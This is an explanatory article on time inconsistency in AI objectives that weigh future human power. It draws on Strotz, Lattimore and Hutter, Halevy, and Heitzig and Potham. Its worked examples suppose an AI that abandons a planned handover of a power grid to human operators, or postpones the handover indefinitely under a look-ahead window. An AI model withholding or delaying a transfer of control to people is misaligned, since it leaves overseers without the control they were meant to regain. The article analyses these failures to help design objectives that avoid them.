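# Time inconsistency in AI plans that weigh future human power non-exponentially

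## How an AI objective can weigh human power over time

An agent is time-inconsistent if it can make a plan, learn nothing new, and later prefer a different plan just because time has passed. Economists have studied this in people since Robert Strotz's 1955 work. It can also arise in an artificial agent that adds up future benefits, weighting each by how far off it is. Some AI researchers propose giving AI systems the objective of protecting or increasing human power, meaning how many goals people could reach if they wanted to. Such an objective needs a rule for comparing people's power this year with their power in fifty years, and some possible rules lead to time inconsistency.

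### Human power as an objective

An AI system with this objective needs a model of what people could bring about, and it favours actions that leave them able to bring about more. It does not need to know what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested the idea in a gridworld, a toy environment made of square cells. A locked door stood between a simulated human and the cell the human wanted to reach. The robot (their word for the AI system) did not know which cell this was and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a proof of concept with one human in a very small world, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately try to make the approach fail.

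An older, similar measure is called "empowerment". In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in *Empowerment* as the capacity of the information channel from an agent's actions to its own sensors. If the agent can perform any sequence of n actions, empowerment is the most information, in bits, that its sensors could carry n steps later about which sequence it chose. It is zero when nothing the agent does affects what it senses. If the agent has four action sequences and each reliably produces a different sensor reading, empowerment is 2 bits.

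Later researchers applied the measure to the person an AI assists. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a method that trains a language model to fill in predictable text, such as boilerplate code, so the person can spend their effort on design decisions. The method does not infer the person's goal.

Heitzig and Potham object to measuring empowerment as channel capacity because it has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals. Their own measure counts reachable goals and takes account of human error. The two approaches differ on how many options an AI should offer a person. An AI that maximises empowerment offers as many as it can. But people choose less reliably from long menus, and in Heitzig and Potham's model the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably the person picks the action that serves their goal and ζ is a preference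 for dependable outcomes. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number is about 19.

### From one goal to everybody's power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops the fullest version of the measure in stages.

The definition starts with one person and one goal, where a goal is a set of world states that the person might want. The person's capability for that goal, C, equals 1 if the world is already in such a state. Otherwise C is the capability expected one step later, multiplied by a factor γ_h slightly below 1. So C is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. With γ_h = 0.99, a goal that the person will certainly reach in three steps has C ≈ 0.97. The probability depends on the AI's behaviour as well as the person's, so how much power someone has today depends partly on what the AI will do tomorrow.

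Individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all the goals a person might have:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

If a person can reach any one of four goals with certainty, and delay is ignored, each C is 1, the sum is 4, and the person has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. Eight such goals would give 3 bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes unreliable options count for much less. Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is the natural choice. With ζ = 2, if the person could reach each of the four goals only half the time, the sum would be 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the person would have 0 bits.

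The next stage is P(s), the present power of all humans together when the world is in state s:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here the sum runs over people. The term 2^(−ξI) is largest for those with the least power, so they dominate the total, and the minus sign means that a larger total lowers P. With ξ = 1, P is 1 for two people who have 2 bits each. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, P is about −0.09, although the total number of bits is the same. Also at ξ = 1, if two people have one bit each, no gain to one can make up for taking away the other's only bit. This strongly favors equality, and Heitzig and Potham concede that some readers will find it extreme.

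Up to this point the measure describes a single moment. Trajectory power, T, covers a whole course of events from the present time t onward:

T = −log₂ Σ γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−ηP(s_u))

The sum now runs over periods u. The parameter η penalises uneven power across periods, much as ξ penalises uneven power across people, and the factor γ_r^(u−t) is the weight on each period. Long-term power, L, then combines the trajectories that the AI considers possible, with one more parameter, ρ, for aversion to uncertainty:

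L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−ηP(s_u)))^ρ]

where E stands for the expected value. Heitzig and Potham derive the forms of T and L from axioms about time and uncertainty. The robot takes actions that lead to higher L more often, without always taking the top-scoring one, because the metric or the world model may be wrong.

The factor γ_h discounts a goal by how long a person would take to reach it, while γ_r discounts a whole future period, however quickly people could reach their goals once it arrives. Time inconsistency can arise when a designer replaces γ_r with a non-exponential weighting.

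With ρ = 1, ranking courses of action by L gives the same order as ranking them by a weighted sum of −2^(−ηP) across periods. The 2025 version used such a sum as its objective from the start. Because these terms are awkward to calculate with, the numerical examples in later sections use "units of human control" that add up across periods. A unit stands for whatever quantity the chosen metric contributes to the sum in each period, and the choice of metric does not affect how the weights behave.

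### Why the sum needs weights

Suppose one policy secures 5 units of human control every year forever, and another secures 3. Without weights, both totals are infinite, so comparing them gives no reason to prefer the first policy. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) starts from this problem, which arises for any agent that may run indefinitely. If each year counts for 10% less than the year before, the weights add up to 10, the totals become 50 and 30, and the first policy correctly ranks higher.

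An agent may also discount the future because it might cease to exist. If it has a 1% chance of this at each step and cares about nothing afterwards, it behaves as though it gave each step 0.99 times the weight of the step before. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) also mentions a practical reason to discount, which is that estimates of distant rewards are noisy and giving them less weight makes learning more stable.

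Heitzig and Potham weight human power over time to express a preference for having it earlier. They don't need the weights to keep the total finite, because their world model always ends after finitely many steps.

An objective can also do without explicit weights. Lattimore and Hutter discuss giving every period a weight of 1 and putting all the risks of delay into the model of the world. They find this elegant, but it works only in environments where rewards eventually dwindle, and the designer can no longer directly set how short-sighted the agent is.

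### Four ways to weigh the future

A weight function, which economists call a discount function, is a rule w(d) for how much human power d periods ahead counts in the AI's present evaluation. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows any rule that gives the present a weight of 1 and every future period a weight between 0 and 1. Four families of weight functions are relevant here.

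Exponential weights, w(d) = γ^d, shrink by the same factor every period. They are the standard choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, and Heitzig and Potham use them too.

Hyperbolic weights have the form w(d) = 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k makes the initial drop steeper. Skalse and Abate point to a long line of behavioural research in which this curve fits human choices better than an exponential one.

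Quasi-hyperbolic weights are 1 for the present and βδ^d for a period d steps later, with β below 1. The weight drops by an extra factor of β between the present and the next period, then declines exponentially. Economists associate this form with Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, which studies how consumers save.

A fixed look-ahead window gives full weight to every period up to n and none to later ones. Skalse and Abate call this bounded planning. It looks more like an engineering shortcut than a view about the future. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead use it routinely.

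The values below follow directly from the definitions, with parameters picked for illustration.

| Weight function | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.349 | 0.005 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.020 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.490 | 0.452 | 0.303 |
| Look-ahead window, n = 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

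With these parameters, the hyperbolic evaluator gives less weight than the exponential one to power ten years out, but about four times as much weight to power fifty years out. The curves cross between years 33 and 34, so a non-exponential evaluator is not necessarily short-sighted.

How fast the weights decline matters more than how large they are. Under the exponential weights, each year counts for 90% as much as the year before it, however far in the future the two years are. Under the hyperbolic weights, next year counts for 50% as much as this year, but year 51 counts for 98% as much as year 50. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk*, the defining difference is that only exponential weights keep a constant ratio between periods a fixed distance apart.

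Hyperbolic weights also don't prevent infinite totals, because they fall so slowly that their sum has no limit. Skalse and Abate avoid this problem by assuming, for most of their results, that every task ends. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and changes little else.

### Replanning

Replanning means computing the best policy again at a later date, from the same kind of objective. Many systems do it constantly. In receding-horizon control, a standard method in robotics, the controller plans N actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the robot's new state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as a practical substitute for solving a problem with no final step all at once, and it often performs almost as well.

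Agents built on language models vary more. Some write out a plan before every action, while others plan at intervals or never. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) prompted the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to plan every step, every second step, every fourth and so on, in two game-like environments with 100 runs each. An intermediate frequency did best. Paglieri and colleagues attribute part of the harm from constant planning to instability, because an agent that keeps producing imperfect plans backtracks and switches between sub-goals. This behavior resembles time inconsistency, but it comes from noise in the plans and better planning would remove it, whereas time inconsistency can persist even when the agent computes every plan perfectly.

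A plan may also change because a developer updates the system or replaces it with another. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page records that on November 23, 2026, the company told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22, 2027, and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. The example doesn't depend on either model having a human-power objective. If a project runs past such a retirement date, the successor may work out the remaining steps for itself and reject its predecessor's plan, even though neither system has changed its own plan.

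An agent usually replans because something has happened that its old plan did not allow for. The harder case is an agent that replans without new information. Whether its weights have changed then depends on whether they are sliding or calendar weights. Sliding weights depend on the distance from whenever the agent evaluates its plan, so they restart at each replanning. With the hyperbolic weights in the table, an AI planning in 2027 gives the year 2037 a weight of 1/11, and the same AI replanning in 2036 gives it 1/2. Heitzig and Potham's weights also slide, since the exponent u − t counts from the current time t, and so does a ten-year window that moves forward with the agent. Calendar weights, such as a rule that counts every year up to 2050 and nothing later, are attached to fixed dates and do not change when the agent replans.

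Lattimore and Hutter formally describe an agent that replans at every step, and they call its behaviour the mixed policy. At each step, the agent finds the policy that is best by the weights it holds at that time, takes the first action of that policy, and then repeats the calculation at the next step. The resulting behaviour combines the first actions of many different plans and need not match any of them.

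## When the passage of time alone reverses a plan

Suppose an AI runs a power grid and can hand it over to human operators, a process that takes three years. In year 0 the AI prepares for the handover, which pulls operators away from other work and lowers human control by 1 unit. In year 1 it carries out the transfer, and the disruption lowers human control by 16 units. In year 2 human control rises by 30 units. After the preparation, the AI can still cancel the transfer, in which case human control changes no further. The AI knows these numbers from the start, and they turn out to be right.

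The AI uses the hyperbolic weights w(d) = 1/(1 + d), so next year counts for half as much as this year and the year after for a third. In year 0 the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1

which beats doing nothing. A year later the preparation is in the past. The transfer is now in the present and counts fully, while the gain is one year away and counts for half. Carrying on is worth

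−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1

and calling it off is worth 0. The AI now prefers to stop, although everything has gone as it expected.

The numbers come from Skalse and Abate's example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and the benefits are worth 30. The best plan at first is to buy the membership and then exercise, but once the person has bought it, the best plan is to go home.

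The AI should finish the transfer only if a unit of control in year 2 counts for more than 16/30 (about 0.53) as much as a unit in year 1. That ratio is (1/3)/(1/2), or about 0.67, when the AI evaluates the plan in year 0, but 0.5 when it evaluates the plan in year 1. The plan reverses because the threshold lies between these ratios. If the gain were 35, the AI would start and finish the transfer, and if it were 25, it would never start. With these costs, only gains between 27 and 32 produce a reversal, so an AI with hyperbolic weights could run for a long time without reversing a plan.

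Under exponential weights, the plan is worth −1 − 16γ + 30γ² in year 0, which equals −1 + γ(30γ − 16). In year 1, carrying on is worth 30γ − 16. In year 0 this value is multiplied by γ, which shrinks it without changing its sign, so in both years the transfer is worth finishing only if 30γ exceeds 16. The AI therefore never plans the transfer and then abandons it, whatever the value of γ. With γ = 0.9, it starts and finishes. With γ = 0.55, finishing would be worthwhile, but not by enough to outweigh the preparation, so it never starts.

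### Reversals and new information

An AI can also abandon the transfer for the ordinary reason that it learns something new. Suppose it has exponential weights with γ = 0.6. In year 0 it values the plan at −1 − 9.6 + 10.8 = +0.2 and starts. In year 1 it learns that the gain will be 25 instead of 30. Carrying on is now worth −16 + 15 = −1, as it was for the hyperbolic AI, so it stops too.

However, this AI has not changed its standards. By its year-0 weights, finishing for a gain of 25 is worth −9.6 + 9 = −0.6, so a complete plan made in year 0 would have included an instruction to stop on hearing this news. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines time consistency in a way that covers such cases. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, including whatever the agent may learn on the way. Weights are time-consistent if, in every environment, the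 same policies are best at every planning date. An AI that stops after bad news is following its original policy, whereas the hyperbolic AI departs from its own.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, isolated the problem in the same way, by imagining a person who plans their spending, can reconsider later, and whose expectations about their desires and means all prove correct. In general, such a person will still not keep to the plan.

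### Strotz's theorem

Strotz proved that if weights depend only on distance from the present, only exponential weights guarantee consistent plans. In Strotz's example, someone decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. Under exponential weights, the relative importance of those two years is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person makes the same choice when facing the decision again.

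Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to agents whose weights may change in any way as they age. Let w_k(t) be the weight that an AI planning at date k gives to date t. Their theorem states that the weights are time-consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a positive constant α_k such that

w_k(t) = α_k · w_0(t) for all dates t from k onward.

Replanning can scale the remaining weights without reversing the plan, as long as their proportions stay the same. In the transfer example, the proportions change. Between year 0 and year 1, the weight on year 1 doubles from 1/2 to 1, while the weight on year 2 grows only by half, from 1/3 to 1/2.

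One direction of the proof is short. Each policy's score is a weighted sum, so if all the weights grow by the same factor, so do all the scores, and the policies' ranking stays the same. Ekeland, Long and Zhou (2015), in *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations*, make the equivalent point in continuous time: letting T years pass multiplies every exponentially weighted total by e^(δT), where δ is the discount rate.

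For the other direction, suppose the proportions do change. Then there are two dates, t₁ and a later t₂, whose relative weight w(t₂)/w(t₁) is different at date k from what it was at date 0. Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment with a single choice, between r units at t₁ and 1 unit at t₂, and set r halfway between the two ratios. An agent should wait for t₂ whenever the relative weight is above r. Since r lies between the ratios, the best choice at date 0 is no longer the best at date k. (A separate step covers dates whose weight is zero at one planning date and positive at another.)

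With the weights from the transfer example, the ratios are 2/3 and 1/2, so r = 7/12. In year 0, the smaller, earlier amount scores 0.29 and the full unit scores 0.33, so the AI plans to wait. In year 1, the smaller amount scores 0.58 and the full unit scores 0.50, so the AI takes the smaller amount.

The theorem is about which weights guarantee consistent plans in every environment. If the proportions between the weights change, plans will be inconsistent in at least one environment, but a particular AI might never encounter such an environment.

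Strotz's result now takes only a few lines. For sliding weights, w_k(t) = w(t − k). Comparing date 0 with date 1, the theorem requires

w(t − 1) = α · w(t)

for every t from 1 onward, with the same α each time. Since w(0) = 1, setting t = 1 gives w(1) = 1/α. Setting t = 2 then gives w(2) = 1/α², and so on. Writing γ for 1/α, we get w(d) = γ^d, which is the exponential form. Quasi-hyperbolic weights fail at once, because α would have to be 1/(βδ) for the first step and 1/δ for every later one.

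The theorem applies to objectives that add up weighted terms. Heitzig and Potham's long-term power metric ranks plans this way when its uncertainty parameter ρ is 1, and its exponential weights meet the theorem's condition. With other values of ρ, an AI that ranked whole plans by this metric could reverse itself despite the exponential weights. When ρ = 2, for example, the AI minimises the expected square of a sum of terms that are larger when people have less power. Suppose this year's term is 10, and next year the AI must choose between a future that adds 6 for certain and one that adds 2 or 9 with equal probability. Ignoring the slight discount, the gamble has the lower expected square this year (252.5 against 256). Next year, the 10 is no longer in the sum, and the certain option has the lower expected square (36 against 42.5).

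### Sliding weights and calendar weights

Calendar weights satisfy the theorem whatever their shape. They are the same at every planning date, so α_k is always 1.

Suppose the grid AI permanently attaches the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to years 0, 1 and 2. In year 1, continuing the transfer is worth −8 + 10 = +2, so the AI finishes it. The hyperbolic curve therefore causes the reversal only if the AI restarts the curve each time it plans.

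Lattimore and Hutter show that, apart from scaling, every time-consistent set of weights is a set of calendar weights. These include exponential weights, the only time-consistent weights that can slide. Another of their examples gives date t the weight t^(−β), with β above 1. With β = 2, an agent at date 1 gives the next date 25% of the weight of the present one, and at date 10 it gives the next date 83%. The agent becomes more far-sighted with age but never disagrees with an earlier plan. It needs to know the date, because the same situation can call for different actions at different ages. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk*, an earlier attempt to bring hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning overlooked this.

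A fixed lifetime and a look-ahead window can give an AI the same weights on the day it starts work. Under either one, the AI might give full weight to the next ten years and none to anything later. But the lifetime ends on a set date, so its weights are calendar weights and the AI's plans are consistent. The window moves forward with the AI, so each year a date that used to have no weight gets full weight.

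Lattimore and Hutter give an extreme example. An agent can collect a reward once, and the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The reward can stand for the human control that a single handover by an AI would secure. If the AI counts only the current step and the next one, handing over at the next step always looks better, so it keeps waiting. It never hands over, and people get nothing. An AI with a fixed lifetime of ten steps waits until the tenth and secures 10/11. With exponential weights and γ = 0.9, the AI hands over at the third step.

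Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs with such windows, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way. Handovers of power could easily reward it. If operators are slightly better prepared each year, waiting one more year always looks a little better than acting now. A fixed lifetime avoids this problem, but the designer has to choose the end date in advance, and the AI will then ignore whatever happens to people after it.

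### Stationarity and time invariance

Discussions of time inconsistency often run together three properties that Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates.

- **Stationarity** concerns preferences at one planning date. Delaying two options by the same amount does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- **Time invariance** means that the agent applies the same rule at every planning date, measuring time from its own present.
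- **Time consistency** means that the agent ranks the same dated options in the same way at every planning date.

Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. For example, suppose an agent with stationary and time-invariant preferences is indifferent between two options today. By time invariance, next year it will be indifferent between the same two options moved one year later. By stationarity, it will also be indifferent between the original two options, as time consistency requires.

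An AI with sliding exponential weights is consistent because sliding weights give time invariance and exponential weights give stationarity. Sliding hyperbolic weights lack stationarity, so the AI's plans can be inconsistent, as in the transfer example. If the hyperbolic weights are fixed to the calendar instead, the AI has neither property, but its plans are consistent.

An AI can also be inconsistent over time even if its weights are exponential at every planning date. Suppose it plans the transfer with γ = 0.9, and a developer then changes γ to 0.5. The plan is worth +8.9 in year 0, but continuing it is worth −1 in year 1.

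Halevy found the human equivalent of this case. Economics students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 and a slightly different sum a week later. They made the choice for payments starting that day and for payments starting in four weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again, with the $100 now available immediately. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 61 were time-inconsistent. Of those 61, 25 had stationary preferences, so a test on the first day alone would have missed them. Another 15 students were non-stationary but consistent. Halevy suggests that some of them may have doubted at first that the experimenter would pay, which would have made them reluctant to wait for any future payment. Someone with such doubts can be more patient about distant payments without ever changing their plan.

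These results suggest how to test whether an AI system reverses its plans, though they don't show how often this happens. The tester should give the system the same choice, with the same dates and the same information, at two different times. Giving it two choices today, with outcomes at different distances in the future, tests only for stationarity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity, and there seems little reason to demand stationarity of an AI for its own sake.

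### Which way the plan changes

Hyperbolic weights are well known for making people give in to temptation, but other non-exponential weights can have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI can secure either 4 units of human control in year 10 or 5 units in year 11. The table shows which option ranks higher at four planning dates, using the same parameters as the previous section's table of weights.

| Weights | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
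|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | later | later | later | later |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | later | later | earlier | earlier |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.99 | later | later | later | earlier |
| Look-ahead window, n = 10 | earlier | later | later | later |

The direction of the reversal depends on how much each period counts relative to the one before it. Under hyperbolic weights, this ratio is lowest in the near future, so as the two options approach, the extra year of waiting discounts the later option more heavily, which favors the earlier one. The scores tie in year 7, at 4/4 and 5/5, and after that the AI prefers the 4 units. *Who Are I* (2021) defines present bias by this pattern, in which the weight of a later date relative to an earlier one, a fixed interval apart, rises with their distance from the present.

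Quasi-hyperbolic weights cause the same kind of reversal, but only in year 10, once the earlier option is immediate. *Temptation* (2024) also covers β above 1, which gives the future extra weight. An agent with such weights keeps revising its plans in favor of the future.

A look-ahead window shifts the choice toward the later option as time passes. In year 0, the 5 units lie just outside the window and count for nothing. A year later they are inside it and count fully. In the terms of *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016), impatience is decreasing if delaying two equally good options by the same amount favours the later one, and increasing if it favours the earlier one. An agent with sliding weights and decreasing impatience comes to favour earlier options as they approach, while one with sliding weights and increasing impatience comes to favour later ones. Strotz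 also noticed the second possibility, writing in a footnote that weights that rise with distance would produce a miser who saves for a planned expense and keeps postponing it.

If an AI is supposed to hand over power, hyperbolic weights can make it abandon the handover when the downsides arrive, and a window can make it postpone the handover indefinitely.

People who change their plans do not reliably shift toward the sooner reward either. Of the 61 time-inconsistent students in Halevy's study, 37 shifted toward the sooner payment, which is not significantly different from half.

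### How much a small inconsistency costs

Computers round numbers and cut calculations short, so a real system's weights may not be exactly exponential even if its designer wanted them to be. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small departures from exponential weights cause little regret, which is how much the agent loses, judged by the weights of its first plan, by replanning at every step instead of following that plan. An AI that prepares the grid transfer and then calls it off ends with −1 by its year-0 weights. Completing the transfer would have given it +1, so its regret is 2.

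Suppose the reward in each period lies between 0 and 1. Let Δ_k be the total change in the weights on all later dates when the agent moves from date k to date k + 1. Then

regret ≤ ε + the sum of Δ_k up to a horizon

where the horizon is a date after which no policy could add more than ε to the first plan's total. To prove this, Lattimore and Hutter compare agents that replan up to some date and then stop replanning. Letting an agent replan once more costs at most the change in weights at that step, because no period's reward can exceed 1. They also construct a case in which the regret almost reaches the bound, so no one can tighten it in general.

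The size of Δ_k depends on how we scale the weights, although scaling never affects a decision. Sliding exponential weights change at every step, which makes the bound large. Writing them as calendar weights makes every Δ_k zero, and the bound then correctly gives zero regret.

Suppose an AI with exponential weights and γ = 0.9 can compute only N years ahead. Over an unlimited future, its rewards could total at most 10. If N is 50, the theorem limits its regret to about 0.05. If N is 10, the limit is more than 2, which is too loose to be reassuring. A cutoff is safe when the weights beyond it are already tiny. The two-step window in the example of endless waiting gives full weight up to its edge, so the theorem does not show that its cutoff is safe.

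### Infinite totals

Plans can be consistent or inconsistent only if a best plan exists, and hyperbolic weights do not guarantee one, because their sum is infinite.

This makes permanent human control hard to evaluate. Suppose the gain from the grid transfer lasted forever instead of one year. Carrying on would then have an infinite total in both year 0 and year 1, and the reversal would disappear. But delaying the transfer by a year or a century would also give an infinite total, so comparing totals would give the AI no reason to act sooner. Lattimore and Hutter avoid the problem by assuming that, under every policy, the value still to come eventually shrinks to zero. With hyperbolic weights, a world in which people keep a constant level of control forever violates that assumption.

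Lattimore and Hutter's other fix is to raise the denominator to a power slightly above 1. With a power of 1.1, one unit of control every year forever is worth about 10.6 units. The original transfer plan, with its one-year gain, is then worth about +0.5 in year 0. Continuing it is worth about −2.0 in year 1, so the AI still abandons the plan.

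## Where non-exponential weights on human power come from

Heitzig and Potham use exponential weights because their axioms require them. This requirement comes mainly from prefix independence, which requires that if one future ranks above another, it still does so when the same opening period comes before both. This is the stationarity condition from the previous section, and exponentially weighted sums are the only weighted sums that satisfy it.

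A designer can still end up with non-exponential weights, sometimes unintentionally, by averaging over people who differ in patience, allowing for a risk of unknown size, copying an official discount schedule, having the AI plan only a fixed distance ahead, or learning the weights from human choices. But these weights make the AI reverse its plans only if it restarts the weighting from the present each time it replans, and in some of these cases it has no good reason to.

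### Averaging over people

Suppose an AI serves two people, Ana and Ben. Ana gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, while Ben's factor is 0.5. The AI treats them equally by averaging their weights.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Average | 1 | 0.700 | 0.530 | 0.427 |
| Average, relative to the year before | – | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

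Ana's and Ben's weights are both exponential, but their average is not. Ben's weights shrink so fast that Ana's make up 85% of the total by year 3, and the average's rate of decline gets closer to hers over time.

Now suppose the AI can secure either 10 units of human control in year 1 or 13.5 units in year 2, and that either option would benefit Ana and Ben equally. In year 0, the options score 7.0 and 7.16, so the AI plans to wait. In year 1, they score 10 and 9.45, so it takes the 10 units.

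Ana prefers the 13.5 units in both years and Ben prefers the 10, but the amount each has at stake changes. By their own weights in year 0, Ana gains 1.94 from waiting and Ben loses 1.63. A year later, Ana gains 2.15 and Ben loses 3.25, so Ben's stake has doubled while Ana's has grown by only a ninth.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that a group is present-biased if its weights are an average of its members' exponential weights and at least two members have different factors. The ratio of each year's weight to the previous year's rises toward the factor of the most patient member. If people's factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on year t is exactly 1/(1 + t). An AI could therefore acquire the same weights as the AI that abandoned the grid transfer just by averaging over a very mixed population. Averaging can also produce quasi-hyperbolic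 weights. If half the population cares only about the present and the other half has a factor of 0.99, the average has β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99.

Those populations are extreme, and a narrower spread of factors makes reversals rarer. With factors spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, next year counts 90% as much as this year, and year 11 counts about 93% as much as year 10. If an AI with these weights had to choose between an option in year 10 and a larger one in year 11, it would reverse its year-0 plan by year 10 only if the later option were 7% to 11% larger.

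People differ a lot in patience. *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts* (Millner and Heal, 2014) cites a review of experiments and field studies in which estimates of people's yearly discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. Some differences may reflect how long people expect to live. Jackson and Yariv mention an estimate, based on Canadian data, that the wife of a 65-year-old man has about 50% more years left to live than he does.

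An appendix to Heitzig and Potham's paper describes a variant of their objective that could bring in this kind of averaging. The main version combines everyone's power within each period and then adds up the periods. The variant first adds up each person's power over time, using a separate discount factor γ_rh for each person h, and then combines the people. Heitzig and Potham suggest that life expectancy could inform this factor. If the parameters ξ and ρ are both 1, the variant ranks plans in the same way as

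−E Σ_h Σ_u γ_rh^(u−t) · 2^(−ηI_h)

which is a plain weighted sum over people and periods. With 0.9 and 0.5 as the personal factors, it can therefore reverse itself just as in the example of Ana and Ben.

Heitzig and Potham give four practical reasons for preferring the main version, including that it provides a single figure for humanity's present power and that this figure can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. They don't mention time consistency, but it is another advantage of the main version, whose single factor γ_r keeps the AI's plans consistent when ρ is 1.

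### Can a better averaging rule avoid the problem?

Jackson and Yariv also consider rules other than averages. They require only unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one course of events, the group must too. They prove that any sufficiently smooth rule that meets this requirement, and is also time-consistent by their definition, must follow the preferences of a single person. Voting does not solve the problem either, because over a rich enough set of options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves the AI with no best plan.

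Their model assumes that everyone shares the same stream of benefits. This fits human power poorly, because one person can gain power while another loses it. *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) gives a related result that, according to Jackson and Yariv, covers people with separate streams. If a group's preferences respect unanimity, ignore the past and are time-consistent, they must be a weighted sum of individual preferences and can be stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate.

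In laboratory experiments, Jackson and Yariv also asked subjects to choose payment streams for other people who differed in patience. About three quarters of the subjects made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2% made time-consistent ones. Just under a third chose as though they were maximising the simple sum of everyone's benefits. Most of the others also put some weight on equality.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, dispute the conclusion that groups must be inconsistent. They point out that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity and time invariance, two of the properties that Halevy separates. A group whose members differ in patience cannot have stationary preferences unless it follows one member's preferences. But it can keep to its plans if it does not apply the same rule afresh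 at every date.

Millner and Heal prove that a group maximising a weighted sum of its members' totals plans consistently if and only if each person's influence shrinks over time at that person's own discount rate. If everyone's influence stays the same, the group can reverse its plans. A later section examines shrinking influence as a remedy.

Averaging therefore causes reversals if the AI gives Ana and Ben equal influence every time it replans. Equal influence may seem natural, since reducing Ben's influence each year because he is impatient looks unfair. Millner and Heal reply that the group may care about people's whole lives. If Ben's lifetime total gives little weight to his later years, a planner comparing lifetime totals will do the same, without treating him as less important.

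This defence is weaker when the population changes. Millner and Heal think that groups are more likely to apply the same rule afresh when different people make each decision, as happens between generations. An AI replanning in 2060 would serve many people born after 2030, and would have no obvious reason to give the impatient ones less influence from the start.

### Risks of unknown size

Suppose 0.9 and 0.5 are now two estimates of the chance that people will keep their power through any given year, and that if they lose it, they lose it for good. The AI considers the two estimates equally likely and otherwise gives every year the same weight. In year 0, its weights on years 0, 1 and 2 are again 1, 0.70 and 0.53, so it again plans to wait for the 13.5 units.

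A year passes and people still have their power. This is evidence for the safer estimate, whose probability rises from 50% to 64%. The chance that people will keep their power for another year is now about 0.76, so the 13.5 units are worth 10.2. That is still more than 10, so the AI keeps to its plan. The evidence has reduced the influence of the gloomier estimate, whereas nothing reduced Ben's influence in the earlier example.

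The same reasoning applies to hyperbolic weights, which Jackson and Yariv note can come from an uncertain risk, an idea they trace to Sozou's work in 1998. Suppose people lose their power at a constant but unknown rate λ. If λ were known, the probability that they still had it in year t would be e^(−λt), and the weights would be exponential. Now suppose the AI's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging over all possible rates gives

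w(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. The curve flattens because a world in which people still have power after a long time is probably one where the risk was low all along. With an average rate of 2% a year, the weight on year 50 is 0.50. If the AI knew that the rate was exactly 2%, the weight would be only 0.37.

After s years without a loss, the AI should consider high rates less likely. Updating by Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each λ by e^(−λs) and rescales the result. This gives another exponential distribution, with mean k/(1 + ks). Putting the new mean into the formula, and measuring time from year s, we get

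w_s(t) = 1 / (1 + k(t − s)/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + kt)

This is the year-0 weight on date t multiplied by 1 + ks. Since that factor is the same for every later date, the weights satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition, and replanning never reverses a plan.

In the grid-transfer example, k is 1. When an AI that updates its beliefs replans in year 1, it gives year 2 a weight of 2/3, so finishing the transfer is worth −16 + 20 = +4. For an AI that resets to its original beliefs, finishing is still worth −1. The updating AI therefore finishes the transfer and the resetting AI abandons it, although both started with the same beliefs and plan.

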